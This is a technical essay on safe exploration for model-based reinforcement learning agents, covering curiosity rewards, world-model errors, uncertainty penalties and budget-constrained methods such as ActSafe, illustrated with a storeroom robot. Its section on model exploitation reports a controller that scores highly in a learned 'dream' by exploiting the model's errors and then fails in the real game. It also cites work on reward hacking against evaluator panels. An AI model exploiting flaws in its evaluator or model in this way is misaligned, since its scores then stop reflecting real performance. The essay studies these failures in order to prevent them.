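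In a second experiment, Dreamer explored four simpler kinds of grid, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. The researchers then gave it a task in a new grid of the same kind. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable grids, and empowerment worked best in random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either one alone. In the harmless random grid, the agent rewarded for information gain spent its time on walls that moved at random and seldom reached the goal. In theory, such an agent should ignore randomness that nobody can learn to predict, but the researchers found that it often didn't.

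These results are only indirect evidence about Plan2Explore. Dreamer calculated information gain after each move, by comparing its prediction with what it concluded from the new image, whereas Plan2Explore scores a move before making it. The tabular agent is a closer comparison because it calculated the expected gain in advance and planned with its learned model. It still fell into the lava repeatedly, so calculating the reward beforehand was not enough to keep it safe. The agent could die many times because it started a new episode after each death, but a robot in a real storeroom can't reset this way.

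### Learning about danger and avoiding it

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) argue in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that "learning an accurate world model requires encountering potentially unsafe states". But an agent could avoid every unsafe state only if it already knew where all the hazards were.

The usual compromise is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. Suppose a broken crate costs 1, the limit is 0.1 per episode, and there is no discounting. The robot may then break, on average, 100 crates in 1,000 episodes. Latyshev and colleagues point out that the limit has to be high enough to allow exploration but low enough that the final policy is safe.

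With a cost limit of zero, the robot might never learn what to avoid. The SPOWL agent learns to predict costs from past steps. If every past step had a cost of zero, the simplest prediction that fits the data would be zero for every action, including a push over the ledge.

One reply is that the robot can learn from records of other people's accidents instead of breaking the crates itself. There is some evidence for this from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model called Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing. Most of the game takes place in the Overworld, which has forests and oceans, but players can also visit the Nether, an underworld full of lava. A model trained only on Overworld recordings did poorly at generating scenes in the Nether.

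The researchers then trained a model on video from all three regions but gave it the players' keyboard and mouse actions only for the Overworld. In the other two regions, it predicted the effects of actions much better than a model trained without any actions. It achieved 76% or 80% of the improvement that a full record of actions would have brought, depending on how they measured image quality. A recording of the right kind of place can therefore partly replace a visit, even if nobody recorded the actions. The storeroom robot might learn about falls from security footage of crates falling off the ledge, but it would learn little about them from footage of the aisles.

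Demonstrations by skilled workers are less useful for this purpose, because skilled workers rarely drop crates. A world model trained mostly on successes may also predict success too often. Hafner and colleagues guarded against this when they trained Dreamer 4 to perform tasks. Half of the training data showed players completing tasks. To avoid "optimistic generations", they updated the world model's predictions only on the other half, which they sampled evenly from all the recordings.

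Near misses can also replace some accidents. If a crate stops with a quarter of its base over the ledge, the robot gets data about where the ledge is and how crates slide. That may be enough for it to keep crates away from the ledge, even if it doesn't know how they break. Avoiding a danger takes less knowledge than predicting it accurately, so the conflict is weaker than it first seems. But somebody has to tell the robot that it was a near miss, because the robot observes only that the crate stopped. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that nobody ever observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened. A curious robot would also still get a high reward for pushing the crate further, because it has no data on what happens next.

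The robot could also ask for help. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, which Plan2Explore would seek out, and acts alone only when its situation resembles one it has already asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is learnable in a standard technical sense, the agent can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor.

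Cohen and colleagues designed a similar agent, Mentee, which lets a mentor explore for it. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. These methods protect the agent only if the mentor knows where the danger is, and the agent is no longer guaranteed to eventually find the best possible policy.

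### An agent that never goes out

An agent can avoid exploration altogether by learning only from recorded data. Dreamer 4, for example, never acted in Minecraft during training. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of the game played by paid contractors. They first trained the world model to predict the recorded video, then trained the agent to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, they improved its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

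The researchers tested Dreamer 4 on 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. To get a diamond, it had to make a series of tools, including stone and iron pickaxes. It made the stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made the iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a large model pretrained on images and text, made the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes after learning only by imitating the players. Dreamer 4 also did better after training in imagination than with imitation alone, especially at the harder stages.

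Earlier agents found diamonds in Minecraft by playing the game themselves. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, which learned without any human data. OpenAI's VPT learned first from recordings of people playing, then from its own play.

| Agent | Recordings | Own play during training | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | None | About 1,400 hours | Every trained agent found them |
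| VPT | 2,500 hours by contractors, 270,000 hours from the web | 194,000 hours | Found them and made diamond pickaxes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours by contractors | None | In 0.7% of test episodes |

The results in the last column aren't directly comparable. Dreamer 3 had 100 million steps to find diamonds and could make tools with a single command, whereas Dreamer 4 had to operate the game's menus with a mouse. Even so, Dreamer 4 had a low success rate after training on 2,500 hours of other people's play.

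Learning only from recordings also has drawbacks that better training wouldn't remove. Dreamer 4 can't investigate anything the contractors didn't record. Its training also discourages unusual actions by penalising the policy for moving too far from a frozen copy that imitates the players. Other methods that learn from fixed data use pessimism for a similar purpose. The world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in its imagined inventory sometimes change for no reason. An agent that could play the game might discover and correct such errors, and Hafner and colleagues list small amounts of "corrective online data" among their next steps.

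Training on recorded data also only postpones the agent's first real action. Dreamer 4 first played the actual game in its tests, and it failed to find a diamond in more than 99% of them. Those failures are harmless in Minecraft, but the same tests would require 1,000 hours of real attempts from the storeroom robot.

### Robots that learn by falling over

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained four real robots from scratch, without a simulator or demonstrations. While each robot acted, a computer trained the robot's world model on the resulting data and improved its policy in imagined rollouts of 16 steps.

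A four-legged robot that started on its back rolled over within five minutes, stood up after about 20 minutes, and was walking after about an hour. With a standard method that doesn't use a world model, the robot learned to roll over in the same time but not to stand. The researchers then pushed the walking robot with a pole, and within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. Two robot arms learned to move objects between bins in eight to ten hours, reaching 2.5 and 3.1 objects a minute, close to the rate of a person operating the arm. A small wheeled robot learned to find its way to a fixed spot in two hours.

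One of the arms stood near large windows, and the researchers had trained it after sunset to keep the lighting constant. When the sun rose, strong light fell across the scene and the arm's performance collapsed, but it recovered after about five hours of further practice. The arm could not have learned what the sunrise would look like from any number of rollouts based on the night-time data. Dreamer 4 has no comparable way to recover from a change that is missing from its recordings.

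More recent work on robots also keeps collecting real data. *WorldSample* (2026) describes a robot whose world model imagines variations on the robot's real movements. Meanwhile the robot keeps practising, and each new attempt helps train the world model.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that real-world practice takes time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Wu and colleagues report that many hours of practice wear robots out, and that they may need repairs. They filtered the four-legged robot's commands to protect its motors, fitted it with a printed protective shell, and stepped in whenever it reached the edge of its training area. They also tied one arm's object to its gripper with string, so that the object was less likely to get stuck in a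 corner. These precautions depended on people knowing in advance what could go wrong, and in these tasks a robot could fall or drop something and try again.

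## How far can a curious agent trust what it imagines?

The robot arm's failure at sunrise was bad luck, because the world changed in a way its world model had no data on. The agent's own training can also make a world model's failures worse. Training in imagination reinforces whatever scores well in the model, and sometimes a policy scores well only because the model is wrong.

### A game in which nobody shoots

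*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), an early and much-cited example, uses a video game in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving it.

Researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The second network could generate a whole imagined game, which the researchers called a dream. They trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable parameters, entirely inside the dream and then let it play the real game.

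In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the dream monsters from firing at all. In some rollouts, when a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the second network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine.

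How much a controller could exploit such errors depended on how random the dream was. The second network gives probabilities to several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often the dream takes an unlikely one. At very low temperatures it nearly always takes the most likely one. At any given moment a monster probably won't fire, so at τ = 0.1 no monster ever fired, whatever the controller did.

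| Temperature τ | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The controller that scored almost perfectly in the dream did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The dream had contained nothing to dodge, so the controller never learned how.

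Researchers call it *model exploitation* when a policy scores well in a model because the model is wrong, then does badly in reality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is worse than an ordinary prediction error, such as a weather forecaster's, which doesn't depend on what anyone hopes for. A policy in training searches for actions with a high predicted return, so it tends to find ones whose return the model overestimates.

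Raising the temperature helped because a trick that depends on one exact response from the monsters stops working when their responses vary. At τ = 1.15 the dream was harder than the real game, so the controller scored higher in the real game. At 1.30 the dream was so hard that the controller learned less, although its real scores varied less from game to game. Ha and Schmidhuber could only tell which setting was best by testing each controller in 100 real games. Choosing by dream score would have meant picking 0.10, which had the lowest real score of the five. A storeroom robot would have to run the same comparison with real crates.

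### What a small error can cost

The dream at τ = 0.1 was badly wrong, so it is natural to ask whether a nearly correct model would be safe. A classic result, the *simulation lemma*, limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in reality. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who published it in 2002. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, give it in this form, for rewards between −R_max and R_max:

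|value in reality − value in the model| ≤ 2γR_max ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the model's average one-step error. The error at each step is the largest difference, over all events such as "the crate ends up on the concrete", between an event's probability under the model and its true probability. The average is over the steps the policy takes in the real environment, with later steps weighted less by the discount γ.

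An error of ε at one step means, roughly, that the imagined step differs from the real one with probability ε. Everything after that may differ too. Future rewards add up to between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so the imagined and real futures can differ in value by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). An error can happen at any step, and summing the discounted steps gives a factor of γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying ε by these two quantities gives the bound. The denominator is squared because a longer horizon increases both the number of chances for a mistake and the reward at stake in each one.

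With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, meaning the model is wrong about one step in a thousand, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 19.8, and the largest possible return is 100. A plan that the model values at 60 is then worth at least 40.2 in reality. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 198. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so they can never differ by more than 200, and the bound guarantees almost nothing over this horizon for a model that is right 99% of the time.

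The formula is somewhat too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr proved the tightest possible version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). For rewards between 0 and 1, the older bound halves, to 9.9 for an error of 0.001 and 99 for 0.01. The new bound is about 9.0 and 49.7, if the error is the model's largest at any step rather than an average. With a 1% error, an agent can therefore still lose about half of the largest possible return.

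A case much like the storeroom reaches this limit, because the step the model gets wrong is irreversible. Suppose the robot earns one point per step while it works on the raised floor. The model predicts that the robot can work there forever, for a discounted total of 100. In reality, the robot has a 1% chance at each step of falling off the ledge and never earning anything again, so the true total is 100/1.99, or about 50. If the robot could climb back up on the next step after each fall, the same 1% error would lower its total by only about one point.

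The bound also depends on a number that a curious agent doesn't have, because ε is averaged over the real visits of the policy in question, not over the stored data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that splits the error into two parts: how wrong the model is on the data it learned from, and how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected that data. The robot can estimate both parts while parked, since both policies are its own. But an exploration policy departs from the old one on purpose, and the further it departs, the weaker the guarantee becomes. The robot can find out how wrong the model is in new places only by going there.

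### Choosing the wrong plan

An agent doesn't always need accurate values to choose well. If a robot's model overrates every route through a storeroom by 20 points, the robot still picks the best route. But if the model predicts 95 points for carrying crates along the ledge and 90 for using the aisle, when the true values are 50 and 90, the robot wrongly picks the ledge.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, bases its definition on this difference. A model is *exploitable* if some policy π is strictly better than another policy π′ in reality but strictly worse in the model. The definition depends only on how the policies rank, regardless of how large the errors in their values are.

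The paper then proves that reversals of this kind are nearly unavoidable. It considers any set of policies that contains some policy together with all its close variations, meaning every small change to the probabilities of its actions. On such a set, only two kinds of model avoid reversals. One kind ranks all the policies exactly as reality does. The other is useless, because it gives every policy the same value. (The theorem also sets aside environments where all policies really are equally good.)

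The proof compares how small changes to a policy's probabilities affect its value in reality and in the model. If some change raises one value and lowers the other, a small step in that direction produces a reversal, a pair of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. A model without reversals would therefore need both values to rise and fall together everywhere in the set. But a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, so if the two values rise and fall together throughout even a tiny region, they do so everywhere, and the model ranks all policies correctly. A model that ranks any two policies differently from reality must therefore contain a reversal in every region, however small. This includes the region of nearly optimal policies, so training only good policies doesn't rule out reversals.

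This is less alarming than it sounds. The reversals may be tiny, and ranking a plan worth 89.99 above one worth 90 does no harm. The theorem also doesn't show that a learning algorithm will find the reversed pairs. Its proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and the theorem doesn't apply to a short list of fixed policies. The paper gives a small example with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly, but it doesn't establish which lists have this property in general.

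To separate trivial reversals from serious ones, the paper defines a model as *ε-exploitable* if reality prefers one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. (This ε is a tolerance, measured in points of return, and has nothing to do with the average error above.) Lobel and Parr's bound then leads to a *safe horizon*. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a worst one-step error δ, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most

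H = ½ · [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It is 100 for γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of one point, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps.

| Worst one-step error δ | Safe horizon, tolerating 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerating 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 37 steps |
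| 0.001 | 33 steps | 106 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 322 steps |

An agent that looks about ten times further ahead needs a model about a hundred times more accurate. To rule out reversals of more than one point, an agent with γ = 0.99 needs a model whose worst error anywhere is about one in ten thousand.

These figures describe the worst case. In two small made-up environments with γ = 0.9, where the largest return is 10, the formula's upper limits on reversals were 8.8 and 8.5 points, while the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. The practical difficulty is δ, the model's largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried. For the storeroom robot, that error is presumably at the ledge, where it has no data.

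Model exploitation affects curious agents a little differently. Plan2Explore holds its predictors fixed while it trains its exploration policy, so the curiosity reward is a fixed score for each state and action, as the theorem requires. The model may then overrate an exploration plan, for example because it wrongly predicts a gap between two shelves that leads to an unexplored aisle. The robot drives there, finds no gap, stores the episode and trains on it. This corrects the mistake within one cycle, whereas a controller that acts only in imagination gets no such correction. But the robot can learn from the mistake this way only if the trip doesn't destroy it or the crates.

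### Five predictors, one mistake

One possible safeguard is for the agent to trust its model only where the model has enough data. The disagreement measure from Plan2Explore seems well suited to this, since the five predictors' predictions differed widely for the unseen corner and hardly at all for the familiar shelf.

But predictors may also agree about unseen places and be wrong. Suppose they predict a crate's height above the raised floor, which was zero in every stored step. The easiest way for a network to fit such data is to predict zero whatever the input, and all five networks can learn to do this. For a push over the ledge, they might predict heights of 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, −0.01 and 0.00 metres, when the crate would actually fall 1.5 metres and break.

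A simple identity shows what disagreement misses here. If y is what really happens,

(1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − y)² = (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)² + (μ̄ − y)²

The left side is the average squared error of the predictors. The first term on the right is their disagreement, and the second is the squared error they have in common. At the ledge the disagreement is 0.00004, the same as at the shelf where the robot has worked for weeks, but the shared error is 2.25. The agent can compute the disagreement before it acts, but it needs y to compute the shared error.

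*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges that score another system's answers. Judges that share an error can agree closely when the risk is high, and judges whose separate errors cancel out can disagree when the risk is low. The paper concludes that the panel's own scores cannot reveal a shared error without an outside anchor or an added assumption. For the storeroom robot, that anchor could be a real push or a person who knows about ledges.

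When the models agree on a wrong prediction about the ledge, the robot earns almost no curiosity reward there, so it has little incentive to push crates over it. This gives some accidental protection, but the robot also gets no warning when a plan is dangerous. If the shortest way to something novel involves shoving a crate aside towards the ledge, the models predict that the shove is harmless, and no disagreement between them marks the plan as risky.

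Plan2Explore has another blind spot because its predictors all read the latent state of a single world model. If that state leaves something out, such as how far a crate's corner sticks out over the ledge, the predictors can't disagree about it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain more generally that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a detail that decides which action is safe. They conclude that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to judge a world model's safety.

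### How well disagreement tracks error

Researchers usually test an uncertainty signal by training models on data from one policy, then checking whether the signal is high where the models predict badly on data from a different policy. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a careful version of this test, which measures the rank correlation between the signal and the prediction errors. A value of 1 means the signal puts all the errors in the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

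*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement in one family of world models had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error on data like that of a policy doing its task, but only 0.027 on data from random behaviour. The correlation weakened as either the starting situations or the actions became less familiar. The predicted futures also drifted towards the training data and away from what actually happened. This suggests how confident errors could arise over a long rollout. The model's predictions return to familiar states, where all the predictors agree, although the real robot would be somewhere else.

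Both results come from one family of models, and the second is inconclusive, so it doesn't show that disagreement is useless there. Still, random behaviour does occur in practice, since Plan2Explore begins with a few episodes of it. The paper also reports that combining disagreement with a score for how close a state is to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone, and took little extra compute.

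Two studies of a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, found a different defect. Disagreement ranked the simulator's errors reasonably well but greatly understated their size. Predictions further ahead are naturally worse and less certain, which could by itself make disagreement correlate with error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) therefore used five methods to control for how far ahead each prediction was, and the correlation never fell below 0.58. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that, just one step ahead, the squared error was 174 times what the spread of the predictions implied, so a typical error was about 13 times larger than the model's estimate.

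The audit traced part of the overconfidence to the simulator's design. Its ensemble consists of five output heads on one shared network, so each member has 89% of its parameters in common with the others. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated 100 steps ahead, though still far too confident. The released version also feeds the average prediction back to every head at each step, which keeps differences between the heads from building up. When each head continued from its own predictions, the share of real outcomes within the ensemble's range 100 steps ahead rose from 4.6% to 33%.

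Error estimates on the wrong scale matter little for curiosity alone, because an explorer only needs to know which of two places it understands less. A cautious agent also needs to know the size of the error, because it has to weigh a possible loss against a reward. If its estimated error is 13 times too small, it will accept many risks it was designed to refuse.

### Short rollouts, penalties and cut-offs

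The simplest defence is to keep imagined rollouts short. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a well-known version that Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts its rollouts from states the agent has really visited and stops them after a few steps. If each step has a 1% chance of diverging from reality, a five-step rollout goes wrong about 5% of the time, and a 100-step rollout about 63% of the time.

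Five-step rollouts that start from visited states can't take a curious agent far into unvisited territory. Exploring well seems to require planning further ahead, as the weak results of Sekar and colleagues' one-step comparison agent suggest. The value network in Dreamer-style agents estimates returns beyond the end of a rollout, but it also learns from imagined rollouts, so the model's errors can enter the policy that way too. Short rollouts also don't rule out irreversible mistakes, because an agent can push a crate over a ledge in a single step.

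A second family of defences makes the agent avoid whatever its model is unsure about. The methods MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, do this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and can't go out to check. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from every imagined reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets how much it counts. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, uses a threshold instead. When uncertainty exceeds it, the imagined rollout enters a state it cannot leave, with a very low reward, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the model is too uncertain. Both methods are pessimistic, because they judge a plan by its bad plausible outcomes.

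The argument behind the simulation lemma shows that a policy's penalised value in the model could never exceed its value in reality if u were the true one-step error and λ were 2γR_max/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, that λ is 198, so a step with a 1% error would lose 1.98 points, nearly twice the largest possible reward for a step. The agent would then avoid anything its model predicts with an error above half a percent. Designers therefore usually choose a smaller λ by trial and give up the strict guarantee.

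The uncertainty estimate u also doesn't equal the true error. The five predictors agree about a push over the ledge, so u is close to zero, and so is the penalty at any usable λ. It also stays below MOReL's threshold. These methods protect the agent only from errors that show up as uncertainty, and the error about the fallen crate doesn't.

Even where the uncertainty signal works, penalizing uncertainty doesn't always help. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that improves a few imagined action sequences at each step and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, measured by the spread among several value estimates. Spieler and Behnke also added the penalty to two existing methods. Scores rose slightly in two of three groups of tasks with BMPC, but fell in all three with TD-MPC2. The second result is surprising because TD-MPC2 was known to overestimate values, which the penalty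 was supposed to correct. In their own planner, the penalty made a difference when they also used it during training.

Pessimism also conflicts with curiosity more directly, because Plan2Explore adds disagreement to the reward while MOPO subtracts it. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent that collects data with a cautious policy gathers most of it where the model is already good. The model then improves little in the places the agent avoids, so the agent keeps avoiding them.

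### Using doubt twice

In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues use one disagreement signal both to reward the agent's curiosity and to decide which imagined rollouts it should learn from. They add five small networks to Dreamer 3, each of which predicts the encoded next image. As in Plan2Explore, the variance of the five predictions is a curiosity reward, which they add to the task reward.

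The second use of disagreement is to filter rollouts. The researchers keep a running average and standard deviation of the disagreement at each depth, because disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer and a single threshold would throw out too many late steps. A step counts as risky if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for its depth. The agent discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are risky (four steps in a 16-step rollout), so a brief spike of uncertainty doesn't rule it out.

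They tested the agent on a highway in the driving simulator CARLA, after 100,000 training steps.

| | Reward | Distance driven | Crash intensity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | 375 | 391 m | 2,449 |
| HarmonyDream, a later variant | 413 | 426 m | 3,128 |
| Liu and colleagues | 476 | 502 m | 3,064 |

On six simulated body-control tasks, their agent averaged 608 points, against 457 for Dreamer 3 and 542 for HarmonyDream. It also did best of the methods tested on four of five Atari games. The researchers chose these tasks and games because Dreamer 3 struggled with them, so the margins are probably larger than they would be on a random selection. In CARLA, each of the two uses of disagreement improved on Dreamer 3 when tested separately, and the two together did best.

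The agent earned 27% more reward than Dreamer 3, but its crash intensity was also 25% higher. It drove 28% further, so if crash intensity adds up over a drive, its crash intensity per metre was about the same as Dreamer 3's, at roughly 6.1 against 6.3. The agent steered and braked less than every other method in the comparison, which the researchers read as a sign of more stable control. Still, it got better at its task without any clear reduction in crashes, and the filter that decides which imagined experience it learns from has no term for harm.

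The threshold is also relative, so it picks out only rollouts that are unusually uncertain compared with other recent ones. Early in training, when the model is still inaccurate, a rollout can be badly wrong but no more uncertain than the rest, and the filter keeps it. At any stage of training, the filter would also keep a rollout in which all five networks wrongly predicted that a crate pushed over the ledge would land safely, and the policy would learn from it.

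## Can a world model keep the real visits safe?

Liu and colleagues' filter has no term for harm. A curious agent still has to make real visits, so it needs a way to predict how much harm a visit might do. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the model's uncertainty in two ways. The agent looks for plans with uncertain results, because it will learn from them, but rejects any that could do too much harm if those results turned out badly.

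### Seeking uncertainty within a budget

ActSafe models the task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget d. The agent knows the cost of each outcome but not which actions lead to it. The storeroom robot, for example, would know that a broken crate has a cost of 1 but not which pushes break crates. The agent starts with a *safe seed*, a set of policies already known to stay within the budget, such as working only in the middle of the floor.

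In each episode, the agent first fits a model to all its data. For every state and action, the model gives a prediction and an error bar, which is wider where the agent has less data. Any model whose predictions lie within the error bars everywhere counts as plausible.

The agent then predicts each policy's cost under every plausible model and takes the highest figure. It may use the policy only if that figure is within the budget. Among the policies that pass, it picks the one whose imagined rollout accumulates the most uncertainty. For this choice it is optimistic, and assumes the plausible model that would lead it through the most uncertain states.

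Finally, it runs the policy for one real episode and adds the results to its data. As the error bars shrink, fewer models remain plausible, so the worst predicted costs fall and more policies pass the test. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops seeking uncertainty and maximises its task reward within the same budget.

Suppose the robot may break an average of 0.1 crates per episode, and only three models are plausible.

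| Plan | Cost under model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Worst | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work by the familiar shelf | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Push a crate into the far corner | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 3.0 |
| Push a crate along the ledge | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 4.5 |

A robot that only sought uncertainty would go to the ledge. So would a robot that checked the average cost, since 0.07 is within the budget. ActSafe rules out the ledge because of model C and chooses the corner. If crates in the corner grip the floor better than model C predicts, model C stops being plausible. The worst predicted cost at the ledge then falls to 0.01, and the robot may go there next. It has learned about the ledge by visiting the corner, because what happens in both places depends on how crates slide.

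### What the proof assumes

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, every policy ActSafe runs across all episodes has a true expected cost within the budget. The central step in the proof is that if the true dynamics are among the plausible models, the highest cost that any of them predicts can't be lower than the true cost.

They also prove that the agent eventually finds a policy within ε of the best one it can reach by expanding from the safe seed. The number of episodes the proof requires for this grows with 1/ε² and with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

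One of the proof's four assumptions is that the safe seed exists. As and colleagues write that ensuring safety is unrealistic without prior knowledge, and they suggest getting the seed from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. The seed also limits what the agent can discover, because each new policy has to build on ones that have already passed the test.

The dynamics and the costs must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in a state or action changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The agent can then infer from one policy's safety that very similar policies are safe. This assumption is hard to satisfy near a ledge, where moving a crate one more centimetre can make it fall and break.

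Smoothness alone lets the set of known safe policies expand very little. In the idealised algorithm, a new policy must be close enough to a known safe one that its extra cost fits in the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 0.1, episodes last 100 steps, the safe policy costs nothing, the noise has a width of 0.1, and the largest cost and both smoothness constants equal 1. The new policy's actions may then differ from the safe one's by only about a millionth of a unit, which is a thousandth of a millimetre per push if actions are in metres. The practical version of ActSafe drops this comparison and tests each policy's worst predicted cost directly, as in the table.

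The third assumption is that the noise follows a bell curve of known width. A bell curve has no upper limit, so every policy has some tiny chance of sending a crate over the ledge. A budget of exactly zero would rule out every policy.

Finally, the uncertainty must be *calibrated*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within the error bars for every state and action throughout training. As and colleagues can show this for a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose error bars widen away from the data. But the designer has to specify in advance how abruptly the dynamics can change, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that assumption.

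Neural networks have no such guarantee. If the robot's plausible models were the five predictors that wrongly agreed about the ledge, all five would predict that the push was harmless, so the worst predicted cost would be zero.

### A budget is not a ban

Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the expected cost of each episode. Suppose one crate holds the only copy of an archive, and losing it has a cost of 1. A budget of 0.1 per episode then allows a policy with a 10% chance of destroying the archive each time. After 20 such episodes, the chance that the archive is gone is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even though every episode met the guarantee.

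The designer could choose a much smaller budget, such as 0.00001, which would keep the chance of losing the archive below 1% over 1,000 episodes. But the safe set can grow only if ε is smaller than the budget, so ε would have to be much smaller too. If ε shrinks by the same factor of 10,000 as the budget, the proof requires at least 100 million times as many episodes. The model would also have to distinguish a risk of one in 100,000 from a risk of one in 10,000, with little or no data on the event itself.

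The theory also assumes that every episode begins in the same state, so for it to apply in the storeroom, someone would have to replace any broken crates before the next episode.

### Ten episodes with a pendulum

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent learned about a pendulum and was penalised for spinning it too fast. In the other, it moved a cart with a pole attached and was penalised if the cart went too far from the centre. After ten episodes of exploration, the researchers rewarded the agent for swinging the pendulum or pole upright and let it plan with the model it had learned.

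They compared ActSafe with a version that used only the average prediction and with OPAX, an earlier curiosity method by some of the same researchers that has no safety constraint. ActSafe had no safety violations during learning, while both alternatives did. On the pendulum, OPAX and ActSafe both explored widely, but OPAX repeatedly exceeded the speed limit. ActSafe earned lower rewards than the other two because it was more cautious.

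These experiments are closer to the theory than the later ones, but they still use approximations. The researchers took the worst cost among a limited number of sampled rollouts instead of searching every plausible model for it, and they discouraged violations with a large penalty rather than forbidding them.

### The warm-up

For tasks with camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models like those in Dreamer. They approximated the worst predicted cost by adding a penalty for ensemble disagreement to the ordinary predicted cost. MOPO subtracts the same penalty from rewards. The researchers again had to choose the size of the penalty by trial.

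They tested this version in Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Each run lasted five million steps, in episodes of 1,000, with an average cost budget of 25 per episode. ActSafe kept much closer to this budget than three other methods. It earned slightly less reward than the best of them, LAMBDA, but at a much lower cost. When the researchers made rewards rare, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the budget only once, on one of the three tasks.

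But these results leave out the first 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, when the agent collected data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. According to As and colleagues, a network with random weights can't ensure safety without prior knowledge, and this warm-up represents practice under supervision. It replaces the safe seed, a policy that stays within the budget from the first step, but it lets the agent exceed the budget to learn what to avoid. For a storeroom robot making one push a second, the warm-up would last about 56 hours, and the robot could break crates throughout.

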